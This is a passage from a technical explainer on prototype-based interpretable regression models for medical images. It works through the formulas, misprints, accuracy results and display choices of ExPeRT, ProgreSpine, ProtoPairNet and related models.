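The equation printed in the ExPeRT paper has a sign error. It adds the entropy of the matching, a measure of how evenly the matches are spread, to the quantity that the program minimises, which would discourage spread-out matches. The Sinkhorn algorithm solves the version that subtracts the entropy.

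### Training the model to match hemispheres

In fetal ultrasound, the skull casts shadows that usually leave only one half of the brain clearly visible. If the left half is clear in the new image and the right half is clear in the prototype, comparing the images position by position matches clear tissue with shadow. Optimal transport can pair the two clear halves, but only if the network gives them similar features.

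Hesse and colleagues added a consistency loss to bring this about. During training, the program flips each image across the midline of the brain and runs both versions through the network. For every patch of the original, it measures the distance to the patch of the flipped image that shows the same tissue, and the distance to the patch in the same position. The penalty is

max(distance to same tissue − distance to same position + 0.1, 0)

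It falls to zero once the same tissue is closer by at least 0.1. The loss excludes the five cells on the midline because flipping the image doesn't move them.

With this loss, the model matched the visible hemispheres to each other in every test image, including pairs where they were on opposite sides. Without it, the model matched patches by position. The training images weren't labelled by which hemisphere was visible, but the flipped images trained the model to do almost exactly this matching. The result therefore shows that the loss works, but is little evidence of whether the model would find corresponding anatomy without such training.

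Hesse and colleagues left out the consistency loss for adult MRI because these scans show both hemispheres. Nearly all patches in the MRI scans matched the patch in the same position. These matches are correct because the team had aligned the scans beforehand, but a plain cell-by-cell comparison would have produced them too.

### What the matches mean

To display the matches, the program cuts the prototype's picture into squares and rearranges them, so that each position in the new image shows the prototype square that matches it best. Readers can then see roughly whether the model compared corresponding parts of the two brains. If it matched opposite hemispheres, for example, the rearranged prototype looks mirrored. The display is coarse because each square is 32 pixels wide, which is about 19 mm on the fetal images (after scaling to the size of a 30-week brain) and about 3 cm on the adult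 ones.

The display does not show which regions matter. Hesse and colleagues gave all patches the same share, so each of the 25 patches in a fetal image makes up 4 per cent of the matching, whether it shows a ventricle or an empty corner. A strong match also doesn't mean that two patches are alike, because every patch must be matched. In the example above, most of the share of the new image's left patch goes to a patch at distance 0.6, even though there is another at distance 0.1.

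The model contains some of the missing information. Each pair's contribution to the total distance is its cost multiplied by the amount matched, so a program could colour the regions where two brains differ most according to the network. As another improvement, Hesse and colleagues suggest replacing the equal shares with importance scores.

Whole-image prototypes also hide a problem that was visible in INSightR-Net, where many prototypes fell on skull or background. The network may still take much of its information from the skull, but the reader sees only a complete and convincing picture of a brain.

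### Predicting from the prototypes within a radius

To predict an age, ExPeRT takes the weighted mean of the labels of all prototypes within a radius r of the new image:

ŷ = Σₖ wₖlₖ / Σₖ wₖ, where wₖ = exp(−(s dₖ)² / (2(r/3)²)) if s dₖ ≤ r, and 0 otherwise

These weights follow a bell curve (a Gaussian) with a standard deviation of r/3, and Hesse and colleagues set r to 3. They differ from the training weights, which depend on the true age.

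The radius makes explanations much shorter. With 100 labels spread over weeks 14 to 31, neighbouring fetal prototypes are about 1.2 days apart. If the scaled distances matched the age differences perfectly, an image at the same age as one of the prototypes would have five prototypes within the radius, and the nearest three would have 95 per cent of the weight. This is the best case, because real distances match age differences less closely. In the INSightR-Net example, the top three prototypes had 33 per cent of the weight.

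The ExPeRT paper leaves out the square on the distance in both this formula and the training weights. Both are probably misprints, because Hesse and colleagues call both weights Gaussian, which requires the square, and Chao and colleagues print it in both places. Without the square, the nearest three prototypes in the ideal case would have 78 per cent of the weight instead of 95. A prototype at the edge of the radius would have a weight of 0.22 instead of 0.01, so a tiny change in the image could move it outside the radius and change the prediction abruptly. The weights would also depend on whether age was measured in days or weeks, even after converting the radius.

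When no prototype lies within the radius, all the weights are zero and the model has no prediction, because the formula divides zero by zero. Hesse and colleagues gave such images the label of the nearest prototype, however far away, so that they could report an error for every test image.

In a display of percentages, this fallback would look the same as a confident prediction. If only one prototype lies inside the radius, its weight cancels out of the fraction and the prediction is its label, whether the match is excellent or barely close enough. If none does, the prediction is again one prototype's label. Either way, the display would show a single example with 100 per cent of the weight. A clinician would also need to see the distance, because the model has no good precedent for an image far from every prototype.

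Hesse and colleagues found that changing the radius affected the error considerably. Since the radius is not used in training, they could tune it afterwards. A larger radius also brings more examples into the explanation.

### How accurate ExPeRT is

On fetal ultrasound, ExPeRT had a mean absolute error of 3.99 days, compared with 4.10 for a ResNet-18 without prototypes. On adult MRI, its error was 5.57 years, compared with 5.89 for the ResNet-18. ExPeRT also had a lower error than INSightR-Net, by about a quarter of a day on ultrasound and 0.86 years on MRI.

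The lead over the ordinary network is too small to rely on. An earlier version of the paper, *Prototype Learning for Explainable Regression*, has slightly different results, in which the improvement was not statistically significant (p = 0.15). The ResNet-18 had an error of 6.29 years on adult scans in that version and 5.89 in the later one, a change larger than ExPeRT's lead in either. The adult test set has only about 112 scans, and individual errors varied so much that the average is uncertain by roughly half a year. The results do support the claim that the prototypes did not reduce accuracy, which is what Hesse and colleagues needed to show, since they did not set out to improve it.

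The earlier version also includes an ablation study:

| Version | Fetal ultrasound, MAE (days) | Adult MRI, MAE (years) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 without prototypes | 4.04 | 6.29 |
| Prototypes compared after averaging the patches | 4.09 | 6.41 |
| ExPeRT without consistency loss or added layers | 4.16 | 6.37 |
| ExPeRT without consistency loss | 3.96 | 6.19 |
| ExPeRT without added layers | 4.08 | – |
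| Full ExPeRT | 3.93 | – |

The adult model has dashes because it never uses the consistency loss, so 6.19 is its main result. On ultrasound, adding the consistency loss to the model with the extra layers reduced the error by a negligible 0.03 days, or about 45 minutes. But it also made the model compare the two visible hemispheres instead of comparing clear tissue with shadow.

The two added layers reduced the error more, by 0.15 to 0.20 days. Patch matching gave a lower error than averaging, by 0.16 days on ultrasound and 0.22 years on MRI. These are single comparisons, and differences of this size could be partly due to chance.

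### ProgreSpine: several prototypes for each age

Spines of the same age can look quite different. One 63-year-old may have bulging discs in the lower back and another may have bony growths in the neck, so a single prototype labelled 63 can't represent both. *ProgreSpine* (Bazargani, Basar and colleagues, 2025) therefore extends ExPeRT to allow several prototypes per age and to work on 3D scans. Its four authors work at Prenuvo, a company that offers MRI scans for health screening.

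The study used 10,611 MRI scans of the whole spine from people aged 25 to 84, all of which radiologists had reported as normal. A separate network first finds the spine and blanks out everything else, because other organs age at different rates. The main network then produces a grid of 12 by 24 by 1 cells with 64 numbers in each. The model has 93 prototypes, three for each of 31 ages spaced two years apart.

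Optimal transport has to correct more misalignment in the spine scans than in the brain scans. A spine may lie off-centre or curve unusually, so the same vertebra can fall in different cells in two scans. The matching is also much harder to read, because each scan has 288 patches, which gives 82,944 entries in the matrix for one prototype. The scans are 3D, but the grid is only one cell deep from left to right, so the matches cannot show which side of the spine a similarity is on.

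ExPeRT's metric loss does not suit repeated labels. If a 65-year-old's scan is compared with three prototypes labelled 63, the loss tries to put all three at a scaled distance of exactly 2, even if two of them show another kind of degeneration. Bazargani and colleagues replace the separate distances with one combined distance per age, called a softmin:

d′ = Σᵢ dᵢ exp(−dᵢ) / Σᵢ exp(−dᵢ)

The sums run over the prototypes with the same label and give a weighted average of their distances, in which closer prototypes count for more. Only this average has to match the age difference, so one prototype can be close while another is further away. Using only the smallest distance would have a similar effect, but prototypes that were never the closest would not be trained.

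Bazargani and colleagues describe the softmin as constraining only the closest prototype of each age, but the printed formula also gives substantial weight to the others. Suppose two prototypes labelled 63 are at scaled distances of 2 and 4. A softmin of these numbers would be 2.24, close to the minimum. But the formula applies the softmin before multiplying by the scale s, which starts at 10. At the unscaled distances of 0.2 and 0.4, the closer prototype gets only 55 per cent of the weight, and the result after scaling is 2.9, barely below the plain average of 3. Unless training makes s much smaller, or the code differs from the formula, the benefit comes mainly from constraining an average instead of each prototype separately.

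### How ProgreSpine compares

Bazargani and colleagues tested all the models on the same 1,069 scans, after correcting the models' tendency to predict ages too close to the average. SFCN is an ordinary convolutional network similar to the one inside ProgreSpine, and 3D-ExPeRT is the team's extension of ExPeRT to 3D scans.

| Model | MAE (years) |
|---|---|
| SFCN, trained on squared error | 3.90 |
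| SFCN, trained to put ages in order | 3.83 |
| 3D-ExPeRT, one prototype per age | 4.44 |
| 3D-ExPeRT, several prototypes per age | 4.10 |
| ProgreSpine, patches averaged instead of matched | 3.85 |
| ProgreSpine, one prototype per age | 4.61 |
| ProgreSpine | 3.61 |

ProgreSpine had the lowest error, 3.61 years against 3.83 for the best black-box baseline. The biggest improvement, a full year, came from having several prototypes per age. Part of this may be due to having more prototypes, since Hesse and colleagues found that ExPeRT also improved as they added them. The comparison with 3D-ExPeRT using repeated labels, where the error fell from 4.10 to 3.61 years, is better evidence for the new loss because the models share an architecture.

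Two rows of the table show roughly how much such figures can vary. With only one prototype per age, the softmin has nothing to average, and ProgreSpine's loss reduces to ExPeRT's. The two models should then perform about equally, but their errors are 4.61 and 4.44 years. This gap of 0.17 years could come from chance or from a different number of prototypes, and it is not much smaller than ProgreSpine's lead of 0.22 years over the best black-box model.

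Within months, an ordinary network without prototypes nearly matched ProgreSpine's accuracy. In *An Artificial Intelligence Framework for Measuring Human Spine Aging Using MRI*, Bazargani, Basar and colleagues (2025) trained this network on 10,611 normal spine scans, divided into training, validation and test sets of the same sizes as ProgreSpine's. After bias correction, its MAE was 3.67 years, 0.06 years (about three weeks) higher than ProgreSpine's. Prototypes do not seem to reduce accuracy in either spine or brain models, but there is little sign that they improve it.

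The later team explained its network with Grad-CAM. In one case, the network estimated the age of a 61-year-old's spine as 77, and the heatmap was bright in areas near the brain, a useful warning that the estimate might not be based on the spine. A whole-image prototype model might have shown several convincing 77-year-old spines without indicating that the match had nothing to do with the spine.

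All these results come from one organisation's private data. A reviewer objected to this in the published peer review of ProgreSpine. Bazargani and colleagues replied that the scans came from ten clinics and two manufacturers' machines, but agreed that the model still needed testing elsewhere.

The same reviewer also complained that the team had hardly examined what the prototypes showed. In response, the team added a plot that grouped the scans by the conditions in the radiologists' reports, and every group contained prototypes. This is encouraging, but 93 scans chosen at random across the same ages might also have covered every group.

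### A published prediction, recalculated

The ProgreSpine paper shows how the model assessed the spine of a 65-year-old. It displays three prototypes with their labels, scaled distances and weights:

| Prototype | Label (years) | Scaled distance | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 58 | 63 | 1.78 | 0.57 |
| 59 | 63 | 3.51 | 0.11 |
| 3 | 25 | 38.24 | 0.00 |

The radius is 5, so 2(r/3)² is 5.56. The weights follow from the distances:

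exp(−1.78² / 5.56) = exp(−0.57) = 0.57

exp(−3.51² / 5.56) = exp(−2.22) = 0.11

Prototype 3 is far outside the radius, so its weight is zero. ProgreSpine's formula includes the square that is missing from the ExPeRT paper, and these numbers confirm that the model uses it. Without the square, the first two weights would be 0.73 and 0.53, and the second prototype would seem almost as important as the first.

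The distances also behave roughly as the loss was designed to make them. Prototype 3, labelled 40 years below the patient's age, lies at a distance of 38.24, while prototype 58, labelled 2 years below, lies at 1.78. Prototype 59 has the same label as prototype 58 but is almost twice as far away, which is possible under the new loss. Bazargani and colleagues point out that prototype 59's neck region is healthier than the patient's, while prototype 58 shares the patient's worn and straightened neck. They also say that the patient's sideways curvature helps cause the remaining distance to prototype 58. This explanation is a radiological reading of two pictures, which they did not test by, for example, checking which patches contributed most to the distance.

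The predicted age is 65.48, but the weighted mean of the three displayed scans is 63, because two have the label 63 and the third has no weight. The other 2.48 years must come from prototypes whose scans the figure leaves out, from the bias correction, or from both. A plot beside the scans gives the prototypes' distances, weights and labels, but a reader can't compare the patient's spine with a prototype shown only as a point.

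The printed weights may overstate the importance of the displayed scans. The weights 0.57 and 0.11 are values on the bell curve before the model divides by the total, so they are not shares of the prediction. Suppose the bias correction changed nothing and the omitted prototypes had an average label of 67. The two displayed scans would then account for 38 per cent of the prediction, because 0.38 × 63 + 0.62 × 67 = 65.48, and the scan marked 0.57 would account for 32 per cent. If the omitted labels averaged 69, the two scans would account for 59 per cent. In either case, the display would omit every scan that raised the prediction above 63.

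## What an average of example labels can and cannot say about a predicted number

INSightR-Net, ProtoEFNet, ExPeRT and ProgreSpine all predict a weighted mean of prototype labels. They compute the weights differently, but several properties of the explanation follow from the averaging itself, regardless of what the network has learned.

A mean with non-negative weights lies between the smallest and largest labels that have any weight. With labels of 28, 30 and 33 weeks, as in the opening example, no such weights could give 27 or 34. So if a model reports 36 weeks and every displayed example has a label below 34, something not displayed has raised the prediction.

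A reader cannot work out the examples from the prediction, because many sets of examples give the same number. Labels of 20 and 41 weeks with equal weights also average 30.5, although the first belongs to the middle of pregnancy and the second to the week after the due date. Even knowing that the labels are 28, 30 and 33 does not determine the weights. The 30-week example could have any weight from 0 to 0.83, and the other two weights could adjust to keep the prediction at 30.5. Redoing the sum therefore confirms that the displayed weights give the prediction, but many other sets of weights would pass the same check.

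### Weights and pulls

A prototype can have a large weight and still do little to move the prediction up or down. Its pull measures this effect:

pull = weight × (label − prediction)

In the opening example, the pulls are:

28 weeks: 0.2 × (28 − 30.5) = −0.50

30 weeks: 0.5 × (30 − 30.5) = −0.25

33 weeks: 0.3 × (33 − 30.5) = +0.75

The weighted differences between the example labels and the prediction add up to zero, as they do for any weighted mean. The sum of weight × label is the prediction, and because the weights sum to 1, the formula subtracts the prediction exactly once.

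The 30-week example has half the total weight but affects the prediction least. If the model dropped it and rescaled the other weights, the prediction would rise by 0.5 weeks, to 31.0. Dropping the 33-week example would lower the prediction by 1.07 weeks, to 29.4. A display that sorts examples by weight puts the 30-week case at the top. This order suits a reader looking for the closest precedent but misleads one who wants to know what made the estimate so high.

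Pulls also reveal when a display is incomplete. In ProgreSpine's published case, the only two displayed scans with any weight both pull the prediction down, so whatever balances them is not shown.

### Compared with what?

A clinician who asks why the model predicted a gestational age of 30 weeks usually has another number in mind, such as the 25 weeks expected from the date of the last period. *Toward Explainable AI for Regression Models* (Letzgus, Wagner and colleagues, 2021) argues that the question has to include this second number, the reference value. A predicted age or price has no natural reference like a classifier's boundary between "cat" and "not a cat", and many explanation methods implicitly use zero.

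In their example, an auction has two bids, 1,100 and 900. If the question is why the item sold for 1,100 rather than nothing, both bidders share the credit about equally. If the seller's minimum was 1,000, the question becomes why the price exceeded 1,000, and only the higher bidder deserves credit.

A weighted mean can handle any reference value c. Each example contributes weight × (label − c), and the contributions add up to the prediction minus c. The pull is the special case in which c is the prediction itself. For the opening example, in weeks:

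| Example | Compared with 0 | Compared with 25 | Compared with 30.5 | Compared with 33 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 weeks, weight 0.2 | 5.6 | 0.6 | −0.5 | −1.0 |
| 30 weeks, weight 0.5 | 15.0 | 2.5 | −0.25 | −1.5 |
| 33 weeks, weight 0.3 | 9.9 | 2.4 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Total | 30.5 | 5.5 | 0 | −2.5 |

With a reference of 25 weeks, the 30-week and 33-week examples contribute about equally, but with a reference of 33 weeks, the 33-week example contributes nothing. The weights are the same for every reference, so they don't show on their own how much each example contributes.

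The reference also changes which parts of an image matter. Letzgus and colleagues trained an ordinary network to estimate age from about 20,000 photographs of faces and made saliency maps relative to reference ages of 10, 40 and 80. For a 96-year-old, the whole face contributed when the reference was 10, but the map narrowed to the area around the eyes when it was 80. A baby's hat contributed more as the reference rose, and Letzgus and colleagues suggest that the network may have treated it as white hair.

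Changing the reference takes more work for pixels than for labels, because the network between the pixels and the output is nonlinear. On five small datasets without images, Letzgus and colleagues compared several methods with Shapley values, a slow but principled way of dividing credit among inputs. Rewriting the network's last layers for the new reference gave errors more than 22 per cent lower than rescaling the old explanation.

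No prototype model described so far lets the user specify a reference value, such as the 25 in "why 30 and not 25?" This would be easy to add, since ExPeRT and ProgreSpine compute a distance to every prototype, including those with no weight. To answer that question, a program could show a 25-week example next to the 30-week one. ProgreSpine's figure comes close to this by including a prototype with zero weight, the spine of a 25-year-old.

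### A distance has no sign

ExPeRT is trained so that the distance between an image and a prototype matches the absolute difference between their ages. An image at a distance of two weeks from a prototype labelled 30 weeks could therefore show a fetus of 28 or 32 weeks. The prototype's weight in the average is the same in both cases because it depends only on the distance.

The average gets its direction from having prototypes on both sides of the true age. If only the 30-week prototype is within range, the model predicts 30 weeks whether the fetus is younger or older than that. If there is also a 33-week prototype and the fetus is 32 weeks old, perfect distances of 2 and 1 weeks are enough to work out the correct age. But ExPeRT's formula, with a radius of 3 weeks, gives the prototypes weights of 0.18 and 0.82 and predicts 32.45 weeks. This error comes entirely from the averaging, and it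 shrinks when prototypes are closely and evenly spaced, as ExPeRT's fetal prototypes are.

### The ends of the range

There are no prototypes beyond the ends of the label range, so averaging pulls predictions near the ends towards the middle. ProgreSpine's labels are two years apart and, judging from the numbering in its figure, run from 25 to 85. If all distances matched the age differences perfectly, an 84-year-old would have neighbours labelled 79, 81, 83 and 85 but none labelled 87 or 89, and the weighted mean would be 83.7. A 25-year-old would get 25.8. Averaging alone would cause these errors of four and nine months.

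ProgreSpine under-predicts above age 80, but Bazargani and colleagues found that all their comparison models did too, including ordinary networks that don't average labels. They suggest that a lack of data could be the cause, because only 25 of the 10,611 people were over 80. About 20 of those would have been in the training set, and nine prototypes have labels above 80. The model therefore has few old spines to learn from and few to choose as prototypes.

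Regression models in general tend to overestimate low values and underestimate high ones. When the data leave a person's age uncertain, a guess nearer the middle gives a smaller error on average. *A Systematic Bias of Machine Learning Regression Models and Its Correction* (2024) measured this effect in models that predict age from the brain's white matter. On data from UK Biobank, a large British health study, four of the six methods overestimated the ages of the youngest quarter of people by 6.4 to 7.7 years on average and underestimated those of the oldest quarter by 6.3 to 6.7 years. These errors are many times larger than the edge effect calculated above, so adding prototypes at the ends would probably remove only a small part of them.

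This bias can exist even when the average error is near zero, because overestimates at one end of the range cancel underestimates at the other. Bazargani and colleagues report an average error of −0.05 years and conclude that the model doesn't systematically over- or underestimate. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with their finding about people over 80.

### A correction that the average leaves out

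Researchers who predict brain age often correct this bias after training. *ReBA-Pred-Net* (2026), which estimates a separate age for each brain region, uses a common version. It fits a straight line to the predictions for healthy people in the training set:

expected prediction = λ₀ + λ₁ × true age

For a new person, the program subtracts the expected prediction from the true age and adds the result to the model's output. If λ₀ is 6 and λ₁ is 0.9, the expected prediction for an 80-year-old is 78, so the program adds 2 years.

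This procedure needs the person's true age. That can be acceptable when the aim is to find brains that look old for their age, but *Brain Age Estimation From MRI Using Cascade Networks with Ranking Loss* (2021) warns that it may be unsuitable for judging accuracy, because the true age is what the model is supposed to estimate. For example, a model that ignores the scan and always predicts 60 has λ₀ = 60 and λ₁ = 0. For a 75-year-old, the program subtracts 60 − 75 = −15 from 60 and gets 75. The corrected prediction equals the true age for every person. The correction is impossible for a fetus whose age is unknown.

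Another version of the correction doesn't need the true age. It solves the equation of the line for age, which gives a corrected prediction of (prediction − λ₀) / λ₁. Bazargani and colleagues fitted their correction on validation scans, using a method from the paper that introduced SFCN, but they don't give the formula.

With either version, averaging the labels of the displayed examples gives the uncorrected prediction rather than the final one. The corrected prediction may even lie outside the range of those labels. The same line as before changes an average of 85 to 87.8.

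When the correction does not use the true age, the program could apply it to each label instead of to the average. The result would be the same because the weights add up to 1. The program could then show a prototype labelled 85 as counting for 87.8, and the weighted average of the displayed values would equal the prediction. If the correction does use the true age, the program would have to show it on a separate line, such as "average of examples 78, correction for age +2".

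### Why the spread of the labels is not an error bar

Examples labelled 29, 30 and 31 seem to support a prediction of 30 better than examples labelled 20 and 40. But the spread of the labels in these models depends heavily on a setting the designers chose, so it is not a reliable measure of the model's uncertainty.

ProgreSpine gives weight only to prototypes within a radius of 5. If distances matched age differences perfectly, the weighted standard deviation of the contributing labels would be 1.65 years for a 65-year-old. It would be almost the same for a 45-year-old, whether the scan was sharp or blurred. Doubling the radius would roughly double this spread without any change to the network. Bazargani and colleagues report limits of agreement, the range expected to contain 95 per cent of the model's errors, of about ±9 years. The same calculation using the spread of the labels would give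 a much narrower range of ±3.2 years.

Real distances match age differences less closely, so the spread will vary from scan to scan, and some of this variation may be informative. But weak evidence can also produce the smallest spread. If only one prototype lies within the radius, the spread is zero, even if that prototype is barely close enough.

An error bar is calibrated if it contains the true value at the stated rate, for example in 95 of 100 cases for a 95 per cent interval. To achieve this, the designers would have to compare the spreads with the errors on scans not used for training, then rescale or discard the spreads. Bazargani and colleagues point out that part of the ±9 years may also reflect biological differences, since two healthy people of the same age can have spines in different condition.

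### Placing an image between two prototypes

In *ProtoPairNet*, Gurung, Ragodos and colleagues (2025) argue that comparing an image with one prototype at a time can't show whether the true value is higher or lower, so they designed a model that compares the image with pairs of prototypes.

Each pair defines a straight line through the feature space, and the model treats age as changing steadily along it. The network turns the image into a point in this space, and the program projects the point onto the line of every pair. It then computes a prediction and a relevance score for each pair, but only the most relevant pair determines the output:

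prediction = y₁ + t × (y₂ − y₁)

Here y₁ and y₂ are the labels of the two prototypes, and t is the image's position on the line, with t = 0 at the first prototype and t = 1 at the second.

In an example from the conference slides of Gurung and colleagues, the model estimates a 26-year-old's age from a face photograph. The pair consists of a 3-year-old and a 54-year-old, with dissimilarities of 1.29 and 1.84. Dividing 1.29 by the total of 3.13 gives a relative position of 0.412, so the estimate is 3 + 0.412 × 51 = 24.0. The slides give 24.08, and the small difference could be rounding. The explanation is that this person looks older than the 3-year-old and younger than the 54-year-old, and is about two fifths of the way between them.

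The slides contrast this with a weighted mean of the same two labels, which they incorrectly give as 22.86. That is the weighted sum, 0.42 × 3 + 0.40 × 54, where 0.42 and 0.40 are the similarities. Dividing it by the total weight of 0.82 gives the correct mean, 27.9. The weighted mean and the pair's estimate are then both off by 1.9 years, the first too high and the second too low. In the other example, the model predicts exactly 9 for a 9-year-old, but the photograph is itself one of the prototypes, so the formula was almost certain to give that age.

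Rearranging the formula gives (1 − t) × y₁ + t × y₂. For an image between the two prototypes, this is still a weighted mean, here with weights of 0.59 and 0.41, and many other pairs could produce the same 24.08. The main differences are that the weights come from a position along a direction and that there are only two examples to look at. The prediction can also fall outside the range of the labels. If an image projects to a point before the first prototype, t is negative and the prediction is below y₁.

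The short explanation is hard to check when the two prototypes are far apart in age. With 51 years between them, an error of 0.05 in the relative position moves the prediction by about two and a half years, and nobody can judge by eye whether a face is 41 or 46 per cent of the way from a toddler to a 54-year-old. A pair aged 20 and 30 would be easier to judge. In *Moving Window Regression*, Shin (2022) had already estimated ages by placing a face between two reference faces of this kind.

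Gurung and colleagues report that ProtoPairNet performs about as well as its black-box counterparts, both in predicting numbers from images and in continuous control, where a program learns by trial and error to set quantities such as a force. The averaging models also lost little or no accuracy.

### Adding up evidence instead of averaging it

Averaging prototype labels doesn't add up the evidence from each match. If an eye matches one prototype labelled 2 and then develops a new lesion that matches another prototype labelled 2, the average is still 2. But doctors grade diabetic retinopathy by the presence, type and extent of lesions, so more damage should mean a higher grade.

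Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Look at What Matters*, described a model that adds up evidence of lesions. It assigns one of five ordered grades, so it is a classifier, although a close relative of regression. It has 14 lesion prototypes, eight for fine detail and six for larger patterns, and 16 background prototypes for normal tissue. At each location in the retina, the prototypes of the same scale compete for a share of the match, and these shares add up to 1. The presence score of a lesion prototype, x, is the average of its 16 highest shares on the fine grid or its eight highest on the coarse one. The model combines these scores into a single number:

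z = α × Σₖ wₖxₖ

The weights wₖ cannot be negative, and the scale α is positive in the trained models. Four ordered thresholds then turn z into probabilities for grades 0 to 4. The probability that the grade is above r is σ(z − θᵣ), where θᵣ is the threshold for r and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the thresholds are 1, 2, 4 and 6 and z is 3, the probabilities of exceeding grades 0, 1, 2 and 3 are 88, 73, 27 and 5 per cent. Grade 2 then has a probability of 73 − 27 = 46 per cent, the highest of the five.

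This design has a reference value, zero, which means no sign of any lesion. Each prototype's contribution also has a direction, since a lesion can only raise the score. But the contributions are no longer in the unit of the prediction. In one published example, a single prototype supplies 70 per cent of the score, which can't be converted into a number of grades, whereas a pull of 0.75 weeks means the same to everyone. Estimating fetal age also requires evidence for a younger age, which this design's non-negative weights can't express.

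Zhang and colleagues trained the model on five public collections of retinal photographs and tested it on a sixth, repeating this for all six so that the test photographs always came from an unfamiliar source. They measured agreement with the doctors' grades by quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, and which penalises large errors most. The model averaged 0.761, against 0.725 for the best competing method and 0.710 for an ordinary network of the same type. The model's additive layer is a simple sum with only 19 adjustable numbers. Replacing it with a small neural network, which is harder to read, lowered kappa to 0.715.

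They also set presence scores to zero, starting with the prototypes that contributed most. On two of the collections, kappa reached zero after they had removed seven of the 14 prototypes this way, much sooner than when they removed them in random order. This confirms that those seven determine the grades, but not that they represent lesions. In a model that only adds up evidence, removing enough evidence of any kind pushes every eye towards grade 0, and kappa is zero when all eyes get the same grade.

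Better evidence about lesions comes from an experiment in which Zhang and colleagues added the same training signals to five older prototype classifiers, including ProtoPNet. The signals used only the severity grades, chiefly by requiring lesion prototypes to respond somewhere in eyes of grade 2 or above but not in healthy eyes. Zhang and colleagues counted a prototype as responding to lesions if its activity was at least three times as dense inside expert-outlined lesions as in clean areas. The share of such prototypes rose from 5.4 to 68.8 per cent, and the average kappa rose from 0.355 to 0.624, although they trained each version only once.

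## Choices in showing the examples and heatmaps

INSightR-Net compares 81 latent patches with 50 prototypes to grade one retinal photograph, which gives 4,050 distances. That is too many for a reader to check, so a designer must choose which examples to show, what number to print beside each one and how to mark the matching areas. These choices can change what a reader believes about how the model reached its prediction, though they don't change the prediction itself.

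The published displays differ in nearly all of these choices:

| Model | Examples shown | Label shown | Pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| INSightR-Net (retina) | 3 of 50 | Assigned before training | Photographs with a heatmap on both the new image and the example |
| Binned fetal-age model | 4 of 34 | No single label; the model predicts a range | Scans with heatmaps and boxes |
| ProtoEFNet (heart video) | A selection from 40 | Measured ejection fraction | Clips with a heatmap on both the new clip and the example |
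| ExPeRT (brain) | 4 closest of 100 | Assigned before training, shown as a border colour | Whole scans, with rearranged squares in a separate figure |

### How many examples to show

The three prototypes in Hesse and Namburete's figure have 33 per cent of the total weight. This share is the figure's explanation completeness, the part of the output that the displayed prototypes account for. In a weighted mean, completeness also limits how far the hidden prototypes could move the answer. If the displayed examples have completeness C and a weighted average label m, the prediction must lie between

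C × m + (1 − C) × lowest label

and

C × m + (1 − C) × highest label

INSightR-Net's labels run from −0.9 to 4.9, so at 33 per cent completeness these limits on the predicted grade are 0.67 × 5.8 = 3.9 grades apart, while the whole scale, from a healthy eye to the most severe disease, covers 4 grades. The real limits are a little tighter because no hidden prototype can have more weight than the third one shown, but the three examples alone still barely narrow down the grade. Reaching 80 per cent completeness takes 14.6 prototypes on average, and the limits are then still 1.2 grades apart.

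A reader who also knows the prediction can work out the average label of the prototypes that aren't shown. Suppose the three examples carry 33 per cent of the weight and have an average label of 2.6, and the model predicts 2.1. The other 47 must then have an average label of (2.1 − 0.33 × 2.6) / 0.67 = 1.85. A display could save the reader this calculation with one extra line, such as "47 other prototypes: 67 per cent of the weight, average label 1.85". The line wouldn't show what those prototypes look like, but it would let the reader account for the whole prediction.

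Showing more examples makes an explanation more complete but gives people more to read. Each patch prototype comes with two pictures, so ten would mean twenty pictures with heatmaps. Hesse and Namburete cite a review that puts the capacity of working memory at about four items. Nicolson and colleagues chose four prototypes as a compromise between describing the model faithfully and not overloading the sonographers in their study.

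Nicolson and colleagues pruned the model, which increased the contribution of the four prototypes shown. On average, the top four supplied 43.1 per cent of the predicted bin's score before pruning and 78.5 per cent after. Pruning also gives a more honest explanation than hiding prototypes, because the deleted weights no longer affect the prediction. But it reduced accuracy somewhat at the threshold they chose.

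The 78.5 per cent is a share of one bin's score, so it doesn't show why that bin scored higher than its neighbours. Suppose the bin for 18–20 weeks scores 10.0 and the bin for 20–22 weeks scores 9.6. The four displayed prototypes supply 7.85 of the first score and, because neighbouring bins share prototypes, might supply 8.0 of the second. The hidden prototypes would then add 2.15 to the first score and 1.6 to the second, and without them the second bin would score higher.

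In *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks*, Soria, Chihani and colleagues (2025) asked, for classifiers, how many prototypes an explanation must list so that the unlisted ones cannot change the predicted class. Their example has five prototypes and two species of penguin. One photograph scores 8 for a royal penguin's beak, 3 for an emperor penguin's yellow neck patch and 2 or less for everything else, and the royal penguin wins by 115 to 47. Another photograph could have the same royal beak score but 7 for the neck patch and 6 for an emperor's beak, and the emperor would win by 137 to 115. An explanation that showed only the best match would show a royal beak with a score of 8 for both photographs.

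In trained ProtoPNets, Soria and colleagues added prototypes to the list from the highest similarity score down, allowing each unlisted score to be anything from zero to the lowest listed one. The list needed an average of 239 prototypes for bird species, 78 for pet breeds and 25 for cars. Ten were enough on average only for handwritten digits. They conclude that nearly all explanations in ProtoPNet's original style are misleading for the models they trained. This verdict is harsh, because the test allows combinations of scores that real photographs may never produce. For cars, though, correct predictions needed 12 prototypes on average and wrong ones 141, so a long list could serve as a warning that the prediction is wrong.

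The order of the examples also matters. ProtoPNet lists the prototypes with the highest similarity scores, so it would put the emperor penguin's neck patch second. *Prototype-based Explainable Neural Networks with Channel-specific Reasoning for Geospatial Learning Tasks* (2026) describes a classifier that ranks prototypes by contribution, which is the similarity score multiplied by the weight for the predicted class. In that order, the royal penguin's yellow crests come second, with a contribution of 2 × 15 = 30, and the emperor's neck patch contributes nothing. Ranking by contribution better explains the royal penguin's score, but it hides the best evidence that the bird might be an emperor.

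Some designs need shorter lists than others. In *Beyond L₂*, Soria, Grastien and colleagues (2026) repeated the analysis on several kinds of prototype classifier. For bird species, ProtoPNet needed 314 prototypes on average, while PIP-Net, whose final weights are mostly zero and never negative, needed 18. They expect pruning to shorten the lists in any of these models. Nicolson and colleagues' pruned model has similar weights, so it may have benefited in the same way, but the completeness of 78.5 per cent is an average and may be lower for a single scan.

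In *The Co-12 Recipe for Evaluating Interpretable Part-Prototype Image Classifiers* (2023), Nauta and Seifert distinguish output-completeness (how much of the output an explanation covers) from reasoning-completeness (how much of the model's internal working it describes). A display with every prototype would be output-complete but not reasoning-complete, because it would still leave out the network's calculations that turn pixels into latent patches.

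### Assigned labels and true labels

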